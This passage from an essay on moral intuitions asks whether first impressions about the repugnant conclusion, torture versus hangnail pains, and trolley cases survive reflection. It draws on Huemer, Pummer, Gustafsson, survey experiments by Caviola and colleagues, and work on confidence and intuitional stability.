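A+ is better than A because everyone in A gains and the additional people have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ because it has higher total welfare, higher average welfare (3 instead of 2) and no inequality. If "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Huemer thinks each premise seems obviously correct, so a person who rejects the conclusion has to give up something else that probably seems true to her.

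But Huemer also complains that most philosophers still reject the repugnant conclusion and assume that the argument for it contains a mistake. If he is right about them, the impression that A is better has been an unusually good forecast of judgment after reflection. It has survived years of study and a strong argument against it, even though the case is very strange. This doesn't make the impression true. Huemer's remark also isn't a survey, and the conclusion's name may have influenced the philosophers he describes, since it isn't neutral. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion*, Tännsjö objects to labels like "repugnant" as slander.

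### Would a better imagination change the verdict?

Pummer grants that nobody can properly imagine such numbers and asks what people would feel if they could. He is therefore forecasting a verdict under idealised conditions. His main example involves pain, though he thinks most of his argument also applies to the repugnant conclusion. Many people feel that two years of excruciating torture for one person is worse than any number of mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and each felt by a different person. Pummer defends this impression roughly as follows:

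1. People can imagine a year of hangnail pains, which is about 525,000 of them, and they can imagine many people who each suffer such a year.
2. As the amount rises from 4 years to 8, 16 and eventually 128, many people remain just as confident that the torture is worse.
3. If some larger amount would change their minds, their confidence should fall as the amount approached it.
4. So probably no amount would change their minds, even if they could imagine it.

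The third step is doubtful. Suppose that a woman with a perfect imagination would change her mind at a billion years of hangnail pains. At 128 years she is only about a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the way there, and her loss of confidence might be too small to notice. Pummer could reply that doublings matter more than years. Going from 4 years to 128 takes five doublings, and going from 4 to a billion takes about 28, so she should have noticed some loss of confidence by 128 years. It is hard to choose between these two views without knowing how confidence changes with quantity. Her confidence would also stay steady if she had stopped paying attention to the number.

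Pummer considers a rival extrapolation. Someone might judge that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture, that 20,000 are worse than two seconds, and so on. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so at this rate about 630 billion hangnail pains would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence once the torture lasts for minutes, hours or days, well before the number of hangnail pains becomes unimaginable. This answers Broome better than the original argument does, since it suggests that people are reacting to the length of the torture and not only failing to imagine so many pains.

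Huemer draws the opposite lesson from a similar shift. A thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy, even to people who feel that no amount of mild pleasure could be better than fifty years of ecstasy. He trusts the first comparison more because people can grasp its durations better. Both philosophers are choosing which of two conflicting impressions would survive reflection, without being able to check whether it would.

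Gustafsson (2022), in *Our intuitive grasp of the repugnant conclusion*, attributes our supposed mistake about that conclusion to extreme trade-offs instead of large numbers. A small version of the case compares 10 people at 100 units of welfare each with 2,000 people at 1 unit each. Anyone can picture a village of 2,000, but many people would probably still prefer the ten. Gustafsson can explain that preference and Broome can't, because both versions trade a hundredfold fall in welfare for a two-hundredfold rise in numbers. But Gustafsson then has to explain why the supposed mistakes are so systematic, since people who were merely imprecise about extreme quantities should sometimes err in favor of the larger population.

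Sceptics about large numbers can also appeal to experiments on scope neglect, the tendency to respond too little to the size of a problem. In one, people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, objects that such experiments compare different amounts of the same harm. A person could give too little weight to the extra birds and still be right that hangnail pains never add up to torture. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also considers this evidence and finds the case for scepticism unconvincing. People might side with the torture victim because they sympathise with whoever has the most at stake, in which case understanding large numbers better might not change their verdict.

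### The same question about thousands and billions

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments that put questions of this kind to members of the public. In one, 427 people chose between a smaller population with 60 units of happiness per person and a population 50% larger with 40 units per person, so total happiness was equal. On a scale where 1 is a strong preference for the happier population and 4 is no preference, the average was 2.35 when the choice was between 4,000 and 6,000 people, 2.23 when the populations were in the millions, and 2.25 when they were in the billions.

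If people preferred the happier population because they couldn't grasp billions, the preference should have been weaker for thousands. But participants could read the ratio of 4 to 6 at every scale without picturing anyone. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that large numbers distort every comparison, but weaker evidence about extreme trade-offs, where Gustafsson thinks the problem lies.

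In another experiment, which had steeper trade-offs, 461 participants compared 1,000 people at 100 units with a larger population at a lower level. Some judged happy populations, and others judged unhappy ones, with the same levels made negative. Caviola and colleagues told half the participants to follow their gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard. In the table, 1 means a definite preference for the better average, and 7 a definite preference for the better total.

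| Larger population | Its total as a multiple of the smaller one's | Happy: gut | Happy: reflection | Unhappy: gut | Unhappy: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

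Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion multiplied its total welfare by 10,000, but moved the ratings of happy populations by less than 0.3 points. Broome would expect this, and so would someone who thinks, for good reasons, that more people can't make up for such a drop in quality of life. The same increase moved the ratings of unhappy populations by 0.7 to 1.0 points, so participants were not simply insensitive to size.

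Part of this difference may come from a dislike of enormous populations. In a third experiment, participants compared two populations with the same level of welfare, one ten times the size of the other. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 (5.12, where 7 is a strong preference for the larger population), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). When the people were neither happy nor unhappy, the ratings fell almost as much, from 4.65 to 3.48. With these neutral ratings as the baseline, the preference for more happy people shrinks from 0.47 points to 0.23 but doesn't reverse, and the aversion to more unhappy people shrinks from 1.61 points to 1.16. This rough calculation suggests that happiness and unhappiness both counted for less as the numbers grew, and that most of the apparent shift against large happy populations was unrelated to happiness.

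None of these experiments tested the repugnant conclusion itself, because even a life at 50 units is far better than one barely worth living. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably also prefer a small population at 100 to an enormous one at 1.

### A prompt to reflect

Telling participants to think hard moved their ratings towards the population with the better total, by an average of 0.56 points for happy populations and 0.35 for unhappy ones. It reversed the average preference for 100,000 people at 70 units, but only weakened the preference for the smaller group for happy populations at 50 units.

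So in most of these comparisons, the first impressions leaned the same way as the more reflective answers. But each participant answered under only one instruction, so we can't tell from the averages how many people would have changed sides. Participants asked to reflect were also told not to follow their gut reaction blindly and that they might come to disagree with it, and some may have taken this as a hint that they should.

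In a final experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare 1,000 people at −100, described as the worst suffering imaginable, with a population of the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. The second population contains far more suffering, but its average is slightly better. Participants tended to prefer it, even those who had been told to reflect (3.65 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 favors the smaller total of suffering). Yet when asked afterwards, participants said it is bad for new people to come into existence with lives that are not worth living but are less unhappy than the current average.

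About 35% of the people who judged unhappy populations favored the better average in the concrete cases but took the opposite view in the abstract question. They can hardly keep both answers once they notice the conflict. Huemer would expect the abstract answer to survive. It may not always do so, since Horne's participants became less supportive of a principle after reading about the surgeon. Few people, though, would defend adding a thousand lives of near-maximal agony once they saw that they had done so.

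The form of the question also mattered when participants weighed happiness against suffering. In one experiment, they said a world of 1,000 people would need about three extremely happy people for every extremely unhappy one to be better than nothing. In another experiment, they judged that adding one happy person to an empty world improved it about as much as adding one unhappy person worsened it (1.64 points above the midpoint against 1.62 below). Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thinks some of the results seem contradictory and that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a whole population differently from a change to one. They also described the happiness and suffering differently in the two experiments, so the answers may be consistent.

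### Judging a different case

People can also give a poor forecast because they have misunderstood the case they are judging. In the experiment with steep trade-offs, 159 of the 622 people recruited misunderstood the welfare scale, including 96 who thought that level 0 meant extreme unhappiness. A reader who makes that mistake will think a life at 1 unit is miserable. She would then have good reason to prefer A to Z, but her preference would be no evidence of what she would think of lives that are barely worth living.

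Other participants understood the facts and rejected them. In the last experiment, 67 of 613 people would not accept that lives at negative welfare levels are not worth living. Several participants in another experiment worried that huge populations would be overcrowded, although Caviola and colleagues had told them to assume otherwise and had included several Earth-like planets in the scenario. Only 47% of the people who compared populations with equal totals could say that the totals were equal, and more than a third gave one person's welfare as the total.

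These misunderstandings don't explain the average preferences, which stayed much the same when Caviola and colleagues changed which participants they excluded. But they matter a great deal for an individual's judgment. If someone has misread the case, reflection should first correct her understanding of it, and her verdict may change even if her values don't.

Trolley cases have the same problem. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov et al., 2018) reports that people replace the stated outcomes with their own estimates of what would probably happen, and that these estimates influence their moral judgments. Suppose a woman thinks that the heavy man has only a 60% chance of stopping the trolley. Pushing him then leads to 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 expected deaths, compared with 5 if she does nothing. If she puts his chance at 20%, the expected deaths are 5 either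 way. She might condemn the push for that reason and still approve of it if she were sure it would stop the trolley, as the philosopher intended.

*Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman and colleagues, 2014) argued more broadly that trolley cases are amusing rather than sobering, don't resemble the moral situations people actually face, and may not engage the same psychological processes. This is a good reason not to infer from trolley verdicts how people handle ordinary moral problems. It matters less to someone who wants to know what she would think about the trolley case itself after a year, because the case will be just as unrealistic then. But if she laughed at it the first time, she may not have given it the attention that even a first impression needs.

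### Whether people can tell

Even if unfamiliarity is an uncertain sign of a weak impression, people may be able to feel which of their impressions are weak. Jennifer Wright tested this in *On Intuitional Stability* (2010) by presenting short cases in different orders. Her first experiment used cases about knowledge, and her second added moral cases. Some cases were clear, and others were disputed, such as a knowledge case about a man whose beliefs about the temperature are always accurate because someone has altered his brain without telling him. The order affected people's verdicts on disputed cases but not on clear ones, and they were more confident in their verdicts on the clear ones. Wright concluded that people have some awareness of which of their intuitions are stable.

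The kidney experiments fit this, since people hesitated longer when they departed from their usual choice. But philosophers who reported a stable opinion about trolley cases were no harder to sway than their colleagues. Perhaps people are better at telling easy cases from hard ones than at telling whether their own view of a hard case is firm. Wright's clear cases were also ones on which nearly everybody agrees, and few people are close enough to changing their minds about such cases for question order to matter.

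The confidence could come from that agreement. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Asher Koriat studied general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were more confident when they chose the more popular answer, whether or not it was correct. So on questions that most people got wrong, confident answers were more likely to be wrong than less confident ones.

In a simple model loosely based on Koriat's explanation, this can happen without anyone checking what others think. Suppose that people draw on a shared pool of considerations about the footbridge case, and that 70% of these favor "wrong". Each person thinks of seven at random, gives the answer most of them favor, and is more confident the more they agree. Then 87% of people will say "wrong", with an average of 74% of their considerations supporting that answer. The other 13% will say "not wrong" with average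 support of 61%, and will feel less sure. If everyone draws seven new considerations a week later, those who said "wrong" have an 87% chance of repeating their answer, while the others have a 13% chance of repeating theirs.

In this model, confidence predicts how popular and how stable a judgment is, whether or not the push is really wrong. How well it predicts a considered verdict depends on what reflection adds. If a year of thought only draws many more considerations from the same pool, practically everyone will end up judging the push wrong, and confidence will have been an excellent guide. But if reflection brings in arguments from outside the pool, such as Singer's account of where the aversion to pushing came from, her early confidence is a poor guide to how they will affect her view.

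If someone feels certain that A is better than Z, she has reason to expect that she will give the same answer next week and that most other people will agree. But her certainty isn't evidence that she has grasped what 2 trillion lives amount to, because a shared failure of imagination could make everyone just as certain.

### Strange or merely difficult

Almost every comparison that seems to test unfamiliarity also changes something else. Wright's disputed cases were stranger than her clear ones, but they were also harder, and difficulty alone could explain the order effects. The trolley dilemmas are stranger than statements about hurting defenseless animals, but they are also more specific. Going from thousands of people to billions changes the scale but keeps the question the same, and this made no difference when the totals were equal. In the steeper comparisons, the total changed too,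 so participants had a reason to answer differently even if they found every version equally familiar.

The kidney choices come closest to separating difficulty from strangeness. Every pair involved the same kind of decision, but people wavered a lot only when the choice was close. So difficulty can make verdicts unstable even when familiarity stays the same. A case can also be strange without being difficult, such as the one about the visitor from another planet who boils children.

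Gold and colleagues came closer to varying only familiarity by using an everyday version of the trolley problem. But a new setting can also bring new duties and expectations, and the reversal they found doesn't show which of the two verdicts would last longer.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same cases but make some people more familiar with cases of that kind. Experimenters could randomly assign half of a group to spend several weeks choosing between kidney patients, meeting such patients and reading about what happened to them. Everyone would then judge the same new pairs twice, a week apart, and the experimenters would compare how often the two groups reversed their choices on pairs that were equally close by each person's own weights. If the people with practice reversed less often, unfamiliarity would have an effect separate from closeness. To learn whether practice also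 made first impressions better predictors of judgment after reflection, the experimenters would have to give both groups the same arguments before asking again.
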